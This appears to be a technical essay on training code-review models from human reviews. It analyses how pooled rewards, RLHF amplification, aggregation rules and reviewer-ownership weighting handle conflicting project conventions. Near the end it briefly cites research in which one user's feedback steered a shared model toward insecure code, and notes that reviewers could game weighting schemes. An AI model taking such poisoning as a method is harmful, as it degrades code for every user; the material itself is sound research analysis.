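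A repository's past decisions also predict its next ones. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. Projects had decided on 1,105 of them and merged 57% of those. Repositories that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests accepted 33% of the new ones, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. With other factors held fixed, the odds of acceptance were 13.7 times as high in a repository that had merged all earlier agent pull requests as in one that had merged none, enough to raise a 50% chance to 93%. The 95% interval is wide, from 6.3 to 30.

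Once Qi and colleagues took the agent and repository into account, they found that merged fixes replaced existing code, rather than just adding to it, more often than rejected ones did. The type of inefficiency and the presence of tests or a measurement did not distinguish the two groups. The difference in replacing code appeared in repositories that had merged between 40% and 90% of earlier agent pull requests, but the researchers could not detect it in those that had merged fewer. A rejection from a repository that rejects most agent pull requests is therefore weak evidence that the code was bad.

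A high merge rate is also hard to interpret. Some agents submit their work through the account of the person running them, and that person usually merges it, often within an hour and without review. A model trained on these merge decisions would learn a good deal about who had permission to merge. When Qi and colleagues ran 30 merged fixes themselves, only 18 delivered the improvement.

### Comments that only look contradictory

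Reviewers who follow the same convention can appear to disagree when the data leave out part of what they saw. Centellas-Claros and colleagues looked for such cases in their July 2026 audit of 383 randomly chosen diff-comment pairs from CodeReviewer. Of the 184 pairs they judged unsuitable, 98 had comments that did not ask for a change, 25 had unclear comments, and 61 depended on something outside the diff. In 14 of those 61, the comment referred to code elsewhere in the same file.

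The kernel's rule on error handling shows how this can create a false contradiction. If a function has shared cleanup to do, such as freeing memory, the general guide recommends jumping to a label near the end where the cleanup happens. If there is nothing to clean up, the function should just return. Suppose one reviewer asks a contributor to replace `return ret;` with `goto out_free;`, and a second reviewer asks for the reverse in another function. Both are applying the same rule, because the first function allocated memory 40 lines earlier and the second never did. If the diff hunks do not include those earlier lines, the two comments produce opposite preferences for what looks like the same code.

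Let $x$ be the visible hunk and let $z$ indicate whether the function has anything to clean up. The reviewers agree completely given $x$ and $z$. If 30% of the functions with such hunks need cleanup, a model that is given only $x$ does best by always choosing `return`, which is right 70% of the time. The noise ceiling is 70% for this model and 100% for one that is given the whole function. More comments would only make the estimate of the 30% more precise.

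Adding the reviewer's identity could make matters worse. If the first reviewer mostly handles code that allocates memory, a model may wrongly infer that this reviewer prefers `goto` and apply that preference where it doesn't belong. The missing context depends on the rule. It is the rest of the function for the cleanup rule, the file path for KVM's rule on function comments, and the project's name for the rule on braces.

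Filtering out these pairs automatically is difficult. Centellas-Claros and colleagues tried it with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, both old models now, and describing the types of unsuitable comment in the prompt hardly helped. Discarding every comment that depends on context would also waste many that would be good training examples with the context restored.

### Separating convention from taste

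*The Standard of Code Review*, a public Google guide, describes how the company's reviewers should settle style disputes. Google's written style guide has absolute authority. If the style guide does not cover a point, it is a matter of personal preference, and the code should match the existing style. If there is no existing style, the reviewer should accept the author's choice. Reviewers can still suggest an optional improvement, but Google recommends marking it "Nit", for nitpick.

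Google treats design differently, because design choices usually rest on engineering principles and not only on preference. But if the author can show that several designs are equally valid, the reviewer should accept the author's preference.

The same procedure could help sort training data. A request for early returns enforces a convention if the style guide requires them, and probably an unwritten one if nearly all the surrounding code uses them. If neither is true, the request more likely reflects the reviewer's taste. The "Nit" label is also useful, but it marks a comment as minor, and a minor comment can still enforce a real rule.

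Many conventions start out as someone's taste. The general kernel guide began as a statement by Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. He calls coding style "very personal" and says he doesn't want to force his views on others, but he requires this style in any code he has to maintain.

A more recent example concerns `guard()`, a helper that takes a lock and releases it automatically when the code using it finishes. The networking maintainers discourage its use in functions longer than 20 lines (Linux kernel documentation, 2024). In the message accompanying this rule, Kicinski called the limit "a bit of my own invention" and invited others to disagree. Three other developers reviewed the change, and the project adopted it. An objection to `guard()` in a 25-line function might have been personal taste before the project adopted the rule and project convention afterwards, so the comments in a training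 set need dates to be classified correctly.

### Conventions change over time

Projects also differ in how new code should be written in files that predate a rule change. Google's reviewers and the KVM maintainers prefer new code to match the code around it. The networking maintainers ask contributors to follow the latest guidelines even in files that don't yet follow them, so that all networking code will eventually use the preferred format. A model that infers the convention from the surrounding code would do well in KVM but make mistakes in old networking files.

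Some rules come with an expected change or a cutoff date. The older QEMU guide requires certain type names to end in `_t`, but it also says that this contradicts POSIX, a standard for Unix-like systems, and will probably change. The kernel guide tells contributors not to introduce new uses of the terms "blacklist" and "whitelist", with an exception for updates to code for a hardware or protocol specification from 2020 or earlier that requires those terms. Code that passed review before such a rule existed is not evidence against it.

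These differences would matter less over time if all projects were moving toward the same conventions. In *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, Tamura and Tsugawa (2026) studied names in public GitHub repositories created between 2015 and September 2025, in six programming languages. They described each repository with 27 numbers, such as the average length of its function names and the share of its variables in `snake_case`, and used these to measure the average distance between repositories created in the same quarter. For Python, this distance fell by 19.7% between the first quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. In the other five languages, the most recent repositories were also more alike than those created shortly before, though the timing and size of the decline varied.

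This shows that naming has become less varied, but not that everyone is adopting one style, because the average distance would also fall if the most unusual repositories disappeared and the rest stayed as they were. The researchers compared older repositories with newer ones, using the code as it stood when they downloaded it, rather than following individual projects over time.

The decline coincided with the spread of AI coding tools, but the study can't show that the tools caused it. Among repositories created in September 2025, those whose commit messages mentioned such a tool used their language's dominant style more often. In Python, for example, 80% of their function names were in `snake_case`, compared with 73% in other repositories. In Java, 86% were in `camelCase`, compared with 78%. If AI tools are responsible, they seem to be reinforcing the style already dominant in each language.

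Local differences also persisted. In every language except Rust, repositories tended to use more similar names if their owners had worked on a project together, even among the newest repositories. The study covers only names in repositories smaller than about 5 megabytes, so it provides no evidence about whether projects are converging on error handling, tests or architecture.

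## What one pooled reward learns from contradictory reviews

A pooled reward gives each version of the code a single score, even when projects have opposite conventions. We can work out that score for the simple earlier example of two repositories, where the convention is early returns in one and a single exit point in the other. The theory applies to comparisons of any kind, but the experiments behind it used chat answers and film reviews, not code review.

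### From two conventions to one score

Suppose that repository A supplies 60% of the comparisons, and its reviewers prefer the early-return version 95% of the time. Repository B supplies the other 40%, and its reviewers prefer that version only 5% of the time. Without the repositories' names, early returns win a share of

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.59.$$

The Bradley-Terry model then gives the early-return version a lead of $\ln(0.59/0.41) = 0.36$. Reward models fitted separately would give it a lead of 2.94 in A and −2.94 in B, so the pooled lead matches neither repository. The weighted average of the two separate leads would be about 60% larger than the pooled lead, because fitting averages the probabilities before converting the result into a score. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive the general rule that a pooled fit reproduces the average of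 the groups' preferences, weighted by how many comparisons each group supplies.

A policy that maximizes the pooled reward writes early returns everywhere. It satisfies 95% of verdicts in A and 5% in B, or 59% overall. A policy that chooses its style by repository satisfies 95% overall.

More data of the same kind would not close this gap. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that when comparisons come from groups with different preferences, a single Bradley-Terry reward has an error that no amount of data or model capacity can remove. In the example, the average training loss is 0.69 for a coin flip, 0.68 for the best pooled reward, and 0.20 for a reward that depends on the repository. The pooled reward has learned almost nothing about return style, although reviewers within each repository are highly consistent.

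### How training turns 59% into 97%

A weak preference in the reward model would do limited harm if the trained model reproduced it as a weak preference. Usually it doesn't. Let $q$ be the share of functions that the model writes with early returns before training, $p$ the share afterwards, and $g$ the reward gap. For this one choice, the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty, in which $\tau$ sets the price of straying from the starting model, becomes

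$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{g}{\tau}.$$

Training therefore adds $g/\tau$ to the model's log odds. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the general derivation.

If the starting model uses both styles equally, the first term on the right is zero. With $\tau = 0.1$, the reward term is 3.64, so the odds of an early return are about 38 to 1. The trained model writes early returns 97% of the time in every repository, and reviewers in B would prefer its version in only 7% of comparisons.

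| Coefficient $\tau$ | Early returns after training, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The trained model matches the reward model's 59% only in the top row and from an even start. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this holds generally and calculate that a coefficient of 0.1 turns any preference above 70% into one above 99%.

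Researchers describe the cause differently. Xiao and colleagues mainly blame the penalty, because it carries the starting model's habits into the trained one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the effect to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty counteracts. Both effects appear in the equation above. The starting model's habits enter through $q$, and dividing the gap by a small $\tau$ amplifies it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without any penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring answer, however small its lead.

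Amplification also makes the result sensitive to each repository's share of the data. The trained model would write early returns 86% of the time if A supplied 55% of the comparisons, but only 14% of the time if A supplied 45%. That change in share would reverse the model's usual style in both repositories, even though neither had changed its convention.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with one that makes the trained model's choices match the reward model's proportions. In their experiments on chat data, a version of this method reduced the mismatch by 29% for one small language model and 41% for another. Matching proportions makes sense when people want a variety of answers, but it would be the wrong remedy for return style because each of these projects has one preferred style. A model that wrote early returns in 59% of functions across all projects would satisfy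 only 52% of verdicts, fewer than a model that always wrote them.

### Borda count and hidden context

A pooled reward favours whichever of two versions of the code wins more comparisons, but the rule is less obvious with three or more versions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) derived it in *Distributional Preference Learning* for data with hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. In code review, this could be the repository, the reviewer, or the part of a function outside the diff.

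They proved that the pooled reward ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule. For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of options, the Borda count of option $a$ is

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ preferred to } b),$$

or roughly how often $a$ would beat an option drawn at random. The proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to come up for comparison, that there are unlimited comparisons, and that the reward model can assign any score to any option.

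Code review data violate the assumption about pairs because the pairs depend on what contributors happened to submit. If contributors to A already use early returns, its reviewers have nothing to correct, so A supplies few comparisons about early returns, however firm its convention is.

This matters because a response's Borda count depends on how often it is compared with each alternative. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three possible responses and two equally large groups that disagree about which of two responses is best. Raising the third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the pooled ranking of the other two, although nobody's opinion has changed. The reversal would happen even with unlimited data.

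Borda count can also favour a compromise that no group strongly wants. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but the medium ones win the Borda count. Something similar could happen with function comments in the Linux kernel. The tip tree's maintainers want these comments in the standard documentation format, while KVM's maintainers almost never do, so a pooled reward might favour a half-finished comment that suits neither.

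Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking agrees with the ranking by average rating when the hidden influences are random noise that affects every option in the same way, such as lapses of attention. A repository's convention is different because it consistently raises one option and lowers another. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average rating from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

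Hidden context can at least be detected. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to produce a range of possible scores for each answer, then measured how much of the variation in scores the visible text explained. On chat data, the figure was 0.89 when raters had judged helpfulness, 0.77 when they had judged harmlessness, and 0.53 when the researchers mixed the two sets without labels. Developers could use a similar test to check code reviews for hidden context before pooling them. But a low figure wouldn't show whether the missing information was the repository, the reviewer or the rest of the function.

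### How votes lose intensity

A comparison records which option someone preferred but not how much it mattered to them. Suppose version X of a method returns `null` when there are no results, while version Y returns an empty list. Most reviewers (60%) find X slightly tidier, but the other 40% maintain code that loops over the result and would crash on `null`.

| Reviewers | Rating of X (`null`) | Rating of Y (empty list) |
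|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.94 |

If everyone votes for the version they rate higher, X wins by 60% to 40%, although Y has a much higher average rating. If the model starts out equally likely to choose either version and $\tau = 0.1$, it would return `null` about 98% of the time after training.

This result depends on the majority voting consistently for something it barely cares about. If those reviewers chose X only four times in five and the others always chose Y, X would win only 48% of the votes. Inconsistent votes in close calls therefore give some information about how strongly reviewers care, and the Bradley-Terry model assumes this kind of inconsistency.

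*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that one comparison per reviewer isn't enough to guarantee the best average rating. The paper measures how far a method's average rating can fall short of the best achievable one in the worst case. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and reviewers choose an option rated 1 over one rated 0 in 95% of comparisons. By the paper's formulas, no method that receives one comparison per reviewer can guarantee more than about 61% of the best average when there are many options. A pooled reward without a KL constraint guarantees at least 37%.

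With a KL constraint, the pooled reward can do far worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which most comparisons involve an option the starting model almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well at the expense of the rare comparisons between the other options, but the policy has to choose among those other options. Reviews of human-written code could create a similar mismatch if the model being trained tends to write different code.

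An alternative is to train on ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary least-squares regression on ratings recovers the average even when context is hidden. Review platforms record some information about how strongly reviewers object, such as the difference between −1 and −2 on Gerrit, or the label "Nit". But ratings would bring back the differences in strictness that comparisons cancel, so a reviewer who used −2 freely would count for more than one who reserved it for crashes. Reviewers who knew how the training worked could also exaggerate their ratings, though Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences too.

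### What the impossibility result proves

Chakraborty and colleagues present their theory as an impossibility result for training with a single reward. They assume a finite number of groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry reward. All the rewards are weighted sums of the same features, whose size never exceeds $D$. Comparisons are unlimited. If group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of them, the weights in the pooled reward, $\phi^*$, differ from the group's own weights, $\phi_u$, by at least

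$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, and the proof requires it to be positive. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their preferences, which is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$ for repositories A and B. The bound is larger for groups that supply fewer comparisons. If a single feature equals ½ for early returns and −½ for a single exit, the bound for B is 0.27, while the actual difference is 3.31. The bound therefore shows that a mismatch must exist but can greatly understate its size.

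Chakraborty and colleagues then show that the mismatch also affects the trained model. Under a few further assumptions, including that training finds the exact optimum of the penalized objective, each distinctive group gets less reward from the pooled model than from a model trained for that group alone.

Their remedy is a max-min objective, which repeatedly improves the policy for whichever group currently does worst. In one experiment, GPT-2, a small, old language model, wrote film reviews. The simulated raters who supplied 80% of the data preferred positive reviews, and the rest preferred short ones. Training on a pooled reward produced positive but wordy reviews, while max-min training produced positive and short ones. This worked because the two groups' preferences didn't conflict. Max-min training can't satisfy both A and B, because a function with several early returns doesn't have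 a single exit point.

A second experiment is closer to the problem in code review. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences about chat answers, and varied the ratio between the groups. As the ratio went from 1:1 to 10:1, the pooled reward model's accuracy for the majority rose from 67% to 72%, while its accuracy for the minority fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than chance.

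### Majority, mean, max-min and unanimity

Different aggregation rules give different answers to the two coding questions above.

| Rule | Early returns or single exit | `null` or empty list |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Early returns everywhere | `null` |
| Highest mean | Early returns everywhere | Empty list |
| Max-min | Half of each, in both repositories | Empty list 91% of the time |
| Unanimity | No decision | No decision |

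In the max-min row, success is measured by the share of verdicts satisfied for return style and by ratings for the empty list. The max-min answers are fair in a way that makes little sense for code. For return style, each repository gets its preferred style half the time, so both end up with inconsistent code, and the policy satisfies 50% of verdicts instead of the majority rule's 59%. For the empty list, the policy returns `null` in 9% of cases to give the two groups the same average rating, even though `null` crashes some of the code.

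Max-min has a further problem when it uses rewards learned from comparisons. Adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't change any of its predicted choices, but it can change which group appears worst off. Suppose A's reward is 2.94 for early returns and 0 for a single exit. If B's rewards are 0 and 2.94, max-min mixes the styles equally. If they are −2.94 and 0, which fit the comparisons just as well, it chooses a single exit everywhere. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of the groups' rewards avoids this ambiguity, but estimating that average requires some information about who made each comparison.

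Using only unanimous comparisons works well for clear defects. If reviewers from every project prefer the version without a crash, that comparison is safe to use anywhere. Where reviewers disagree, as they do on conventions, the model keeps whatever habit it started with. Suppose one reviewer from A and one from B judged every pair of return styles. They would agree on only 9.5% of pairs, always because one of them had departed from the local convention, and those pairs would split evenly between the styles. Shirali and colleagues show that a model trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, is sure to learn the average reward only if it uses just the comparisons on which all groups agree. That would discard most of the data on contested questions.

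Projects also apply their own aggregation rule before training starts. Gerrit requires at least one +2 and no −2, which gives every senior reviewer a veto, so a dataset of merged changes already reflects that rule.

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, argues that developers should openly choose the rule for combining preferences, so that others can inspect and change it, instead of leaving the choice to a pooled reward. In Freedman's system, a jury of reward models ranks several candidate answers, and instant-runoff voting selects one by eliminating the least popular candidate each round. Adding a near-copy of an existing candidate doesn't change the outcome under this rule. That would be useful for code, because a language model asked for ten solutions may produce eight that are almost identical.

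### Where pooling helps

By the same arithmetic, pooling helps when reviewers share a standard and disagree only because they make mistakes. Suppose a change contains a real bug, and each reviewer independently prefers the corrected version 70% of the time. With $\tau = 0.1$ and a starting model equally likely to write either version, training would amplify that preference until the model wrote the corrected version more than 99.9% of the time.

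Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, adapt this idea to raters of unequal reliability. All raters share one reward, and a multiplier, estimated from information about each rater, sets how closely that rater's choices follow it. A multiplier of zero or below indicates a rater who lacks expertise or is deliberately choosing badly. If the method learned A's convention as the shared reward and received the repository's name as information about the rater, it would give B's reviewers a multiplier of about −1. The fit would be excellent, but B's reviewers would be classed as hostile for following their project's rules. The method is therefore suitable only when there is good reason to believe that the raters share a standard.

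Pooling also helps when each project has little evidence. Suppose the corrected version wins 70% of comparisons across all repositories and 75% in one particular repository. Using the pooled figure for that repository gives a squared error of $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. An estimate from $n$ of its own comparisons has an expected squared error of $0.75 \times 0.25 / n$, so it is more accurate than the pooled figure only when $n$ is above 75. Few repositories are likely to have that many comments on one type of bug, since repositories in the traceable part of CodeReviewer average only about 270 training comments on all subjects.

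For return style, by contrast, a single comparison from A gives a lower expected squared error than any number of pooled comparisons. The pooled estimate of 59% differs from A's true 95% by 0.36, a squared error of about 0.13. An estimate from one comparison in A has an expected squared error of $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$.

A pooled reward still gives an answer for a repository that is new to the model, where there are no local examples. If new repositories resemble the mix of A and B, choosing early returns will agree with 59% of their reviewers' verdicts, and no other choice would do better without more information. Advice about crashes should transfer much more reliably. Shirali and colleagues also point out that one common policy may be better where truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. A model should not learn to accept a security hole just because one project's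 reviewers routinely accept it.

### Giving the model the repository

If its input includes the repository, one reward model trained on all the data can give early returns a lead of 2.94 in repository A and −2.94 in repository B, while applying what it learns about bugs to both. The comparisons no longer contradict each other because their inputs are different. The theorem of Shen and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that any group could have supplied the comparison, whatever the prompt, and a prompt that identifies repository A excludes B. Training then amplifies the right preference in each repository, and the policy satisfies 95% of verdicts.

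The benefit depends on how well the context identifies the convention. Suppose the model receives the surrounding code but not the repository's name, and code like this comes from a repository with A's convention 80% of the time. Early returns would then win 77% of comparisons. With $\tau = 0.1$ and an even start, the trained model would choose them with odds of more than 170,000 to one, and it would still be wrong in 23% of cases. Its near-certainty doesn't indicate how strong the evidence was. Letting the model ask the maintainer would help only if training rewarded it for asking when the context was ambiguous.

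Context can also mislead a reward model. If all of A's code were in Python and all of B's in Java, the model could learn that Python functions should return early and Java functions should not. It would do well on both repositories but give bad advice to a Java project that follows A's convention.

Even the repository's name may not be enough to determine which rule applies, since a single repository can contain conflicting rules, as the Linux kernel does. When two maintainers of the same files have different tastes, nothing in the repository determines whose to follow. If the maintainer who prefers early returns supplies 60% of the comparisons and the other supplies 40%, with preferences as firm as those of A and B, the model will again write early returns 97% of the time because one maintainer reviewed more code.

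## Reviewer weighting and the dominance of one reviewer

When every comment counts equally in training, a reviewer who writes more comments has more influence on the model. Some researchers have deliberately increased this influence, because the people who review the most code in a project often know it best. They tested the idea on code review data, whereas the research on annotators' habits and strategic feedback comes from question answering, chat and theory.

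### Two ownership ratios

Lin and colleagues measure a reviewer's experience at the moment of each comment with two ratios:

$$\text{authoring ownership} = \frac{\text{commits the reviewer wrote}}{\text{all commits}}, \qquad \text{reviewing ownership} = \frac{\text{closed pull requests the reviewer commented on}}{\text{all closed pull requests}}.$$

They calculate both for the whole repository, for the top-level directory and for the folder that contains the file. For `arch/arm64/kernel/module.c` in Linux, the top-level directory is `arch` and the folder is `arch/arm64/kernel`. The level can matter a lot. In one C# project, a reviewer warned that a null value would crash a method. The reviewer had commented on only 3% of the repository's earlier pull requests, but on 37% of those that touched the folder.

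The first method based on these ratios was oversampling. In *Improving Automated Code Reviews*, Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024) classed anyone with at least 5% ownership of a repository as a major author or major reviewer. They then included each of one group's comments four times in the training data. Doing this for major reviewers raised their share of the comments from 35% to about 68%.

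A threshold treats ownership of 5% and 60% alike, and the choice of four copies was arbitrary. The later method instead multiplies the loss on each comment by a weight that rises smoothly with ownership, $o$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,e^{1+o}\sum_{t=1}^{k} \log P(w_t \mid c, w_{<t}).$$

This is the ordinary imitation loss with a weight added. The constant 1 in the exponent multiplies every comment's loss by the same amount, so only $e^{o}$ changes the balance between reviewers. A reviewer with ownership of 1 would count about 2.7 times as much as one with none, a smaller difference than fourfold repetition produces. Lin and colleagues tried authoring ownership, reviewing ownership, the average of the two and the larger of the two, each at three levels, for 12 models in total.

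### What the weighted models wrote

Lin and colleagues trained their models on the traceable part of CodeReviewer, which had 141,259 examples after they removed comments by bots and comments that contained only code. They trained the 12 weighted models, three oversampled ones and an unweighted one, and had each model comment on the same 100 code changes. Two of the researchers graded the comments without knowing which model had written them. Once their agreement reached a kappa of at least 0.8, one of them graded the rest alone.

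| Comments out of 100 | Unweighted | Three oversampled models | Average of 12 weighted models | Best weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable to the change | 42 | 38 to 44 | 47.8 | 54 |
| Made a suggestion | 27 | 28 to 31 | 31.6 | 42 |
| Gave an explanation | 8 | 16 to 20 | 12.5 | 18 |
| Raised a functional issue | 7 | 7 to 9 | 11.0 | 16 |

The study's main results are increases of 29% in applicable comments and 129% in functional issues raised, such as logic errors and missing checks. Each figure compares the unweighted model with the best of the 12, and a different model was best on each measure. The model that raised 16 functional issues wrote only 46 applicable comments. With 12 models, one will often do well by luck. Neither result would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for 12 comparisons.

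The averages are a better guide, and they still favour weighting. Eleven of the 12 models wrote more applicable comments than the unweighted model, and all 12 raised more functional issues. But these results aren't independent, because every comparison uses the same 100 changes and the same single unweighted model. If that model happened to do badly on those changes, all the others would look better by comparison.

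The value of some of the extra comments is also debatable. For the model with 54 applicable comments, the number that made a suggestion or raised a concern rose from 35 to 51, and six of the additional 16 asked about implementation choices. Centellas-Claros and colleagues classed 56 of their 383 sampled comments as unsuitable for training because they asked for clarification without proposing or justifying a change.

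Oversampling did less well on a second test. In the first study, all three oversampled models produced slightly more applicable comments than the unweighted model, and slightly more that meant the same as the human comment. When Lin and colleagues recalculated ownership and repeated the comparison, the oversampled models matched the human comment in 14 to 19 cases, against 20 for the unweighted model. But in both studies, the oversampled models produced more comments with explanations and fewer questions that showed confusion about the code. The grading in the first study was also less reliable. On an initial batch of 25 changes, the two raters' agreement on whether a comment was applicable had a kappa between 0.12 and 0.35.

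The idea behind the weights has some direct support. Lin and colleagues compared 88 comments by very experienced reviewers with 88 by people who had no recorded experience in the project. The share of comments that included an explanation was 34 percentage points higher for the experienced reviewers, who also wrote more about defects and less about layout. However, the two pools these comments came from made up less than 1% of the training data. The comparison doesn't show whether a reviewer with 30% ownership writes better comments than one with 10%.

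The base model is also an old one, CodeReviewer from 2022, with 225 million parameters. Even its best weighted version wrote inapplicable comments 46% of the time. A much stronger model may already flag the missing checks that weighting helped this one flag, so the 29% is weak evidence of what weighting would achieve now.

Some later work gives the model more information instead of reweighting its examples. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) describes a system that looks up past pairs of code and review and supplies them to the model along with the new change. Lin and colleagues name missing context as a limit on their method, since an experienced reviewer's knowledge often concerns code outside the diff. Giving more weight to comments that depend on such code doesn't supply the code, and it could train the model more strongly to make claims it can't check.

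### How unevenly people share reviewing

The same dataset shows how concentrated reviewing is. Its comments come from 10,583 accounts in 519 repositories, or about 20 accounts per repository. If 20 people had divided a repository's pull requests equally, each would have reviewed 5% of them, but the average comment came from someone who had reviewed 21%. In the validation and test sets, which contain projects with fewer pull requests, the average was 31%.

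These percentages depend on what counts as a review. Lin and colleagues counted both general comments on a pull request and comments on particular lines. The first study counted only comments on particular lines, and by that count 65% of training comments came from people who had reviewed less than 5% of the project's pull requests.

*Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) measured how reviewers divided the work in five large projects: Rust, Kubernetes and three projects from Microsoft's .NET platform. The busiest 20% of reviewers did between 75% and 84% of the reviews. The median reviewer took part in two to four reviews a month, while a reviewer at the 95th percentile took part in 25 to 51.

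Human comments may also be getting scarcer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied open-source repositories for AI research and development. By June 2026, human comments per changed line had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other pull requests. If the remaining comments come mostly from a few committed maintainers, new training data will be more concentrated in a few reviewers than older data, though the study did not measure this concentration.

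A simple example shows what weighting does to data like these. Suppose a repository has 1,000 comments. One reviewer wrote 600 of them and has ownership of 0.6. Ten others wrote 40 each and have ownership of 0.04. If all comments are equally long and equally hard to predict, the first reviewer's share of the weighted loss is

$$\frac{600\,e^{1.6}}{600\,e^{1.6} + 400\,e^{1.04}} \approx 0.72.$$

Weighting raised this reviewer's share from 60% to 72%. The change matters more when it creates a majority. A reviewer who wrote 45% of the comments and had a matching share of ownership would account for about 55% of the loss if ten others shared the rest equally. Lin and colleagues' models search for the most probable comment, so on a recurring question of style, a reviewer with more than half the weight could determine the advice every time.

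A useful summary of concentration is the effective number of reviewers. If $s_j$ is reviewer $j$'s share of the total weight, then

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j^2}.$$

The effective number of reviewers, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, is 11 for eleven equally weighted reviewers and 1 for a single reviewer. In the example, weighting by comment count gives $1/(0.6^2 + 10 \times 0.04^2) = 2.7$, and the ownership weights reduce this to 1.9. Although the repository has 11 reviewers, individual taste averages out no better than it would with two or three equally weighted ones.

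The average ownership of 21% gives a rough estimate of the effective number of reviewers in real projects. If every pull request had exactly one reviewer and everyone wrote the same number of comments per review, the average ownership across comments would equal the sum of squared shares, and the effective number would be the inverse of that sum, about 4.8. The true number is higher if several people usually comment on each pull request, and lower if many pull requests get no comments.

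### Learning the annotator instead of the task

A model may still learn reviewers' habits after their names are removed from the data. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets of questions or sentences that paid workers had written to test language understanding. A few workers had written a large part of each dataset. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, and ran three experiments.

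In the first, they added each writer's identifier to the input. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that difference could have been due to chance.

In the second experiment, the model had to identify the writer from the text alone. It recognized the five most prolific CommonsenseQA writers with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. It also recognized the person who had written 24% of OpenBookQA, with a score of 0.8. It did much worse on MNLI, where the writing was spread more evenly across people.

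The third experiment tested the model on people whose writing was absent from its training data. On OpenBookQA, Geva and colleagues held out five groups, each with five less active writers. Accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on random test sets of the same size. Each group had written only about 40 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are imprecise, but accuracy was lower for all five. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for about half of the groups.

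Geva and colleagues tested whether a prolific writer's questions were simply harder than average by moving 10% to 30% of that writer's examples into the training set while keeping the set's size constant. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points. If the questions were just harder, accuracy would have stayed low, so the model must have been learning something about how the person wrote.

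A later study, *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022), reports replicating the poor performance on new annotators, but its accuracy figures don't show it. Models trained on questions from a random set of annotators and tested on questions from everyone else averaged 87.5%, and so did models trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions. Accuracy fell to about 85% when the training questions came from the third of annotators who seemed to rely most on shortcuts, such as copying text from the passage.

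One possible reason is that Malaviya and colleagues asked annotators to write at most 32 questions each, so nobody could dominate the data. The task and models also differed, so this only suggests that limiting individual contributions helps.

The parallel with code review is imperfect because Geva's workers wrote the model's input, whereas a reviewer writes the output and a contributor writes the input. A review model would have to infer the likely reviewer from the code, for example from the libraries used in the part of a project that one person oversees. It could then give good advice about familiar files but also apply that person's habits to similar files elsewhere. A test set that shares reviewers with the training set would not reveal this, which is why Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the two sets.

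### When people try to steer the model

In the examples so far, nobody has tried to influence the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed in experiments with small chat models that one ordinary user's feedback could change how a shared model responded to everyone, including its tendency to write insecure code.

Weighting schemes can give people new reasons to act strategically. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that annotators may do so once they understand how a system combines their feedback. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that existing schemes for adjusting workers' weights mostly assume that workers report honestly. Reviewers could easily inflate their reviewing ownership, since a single comment of any kind counts as reviewing a pull request.

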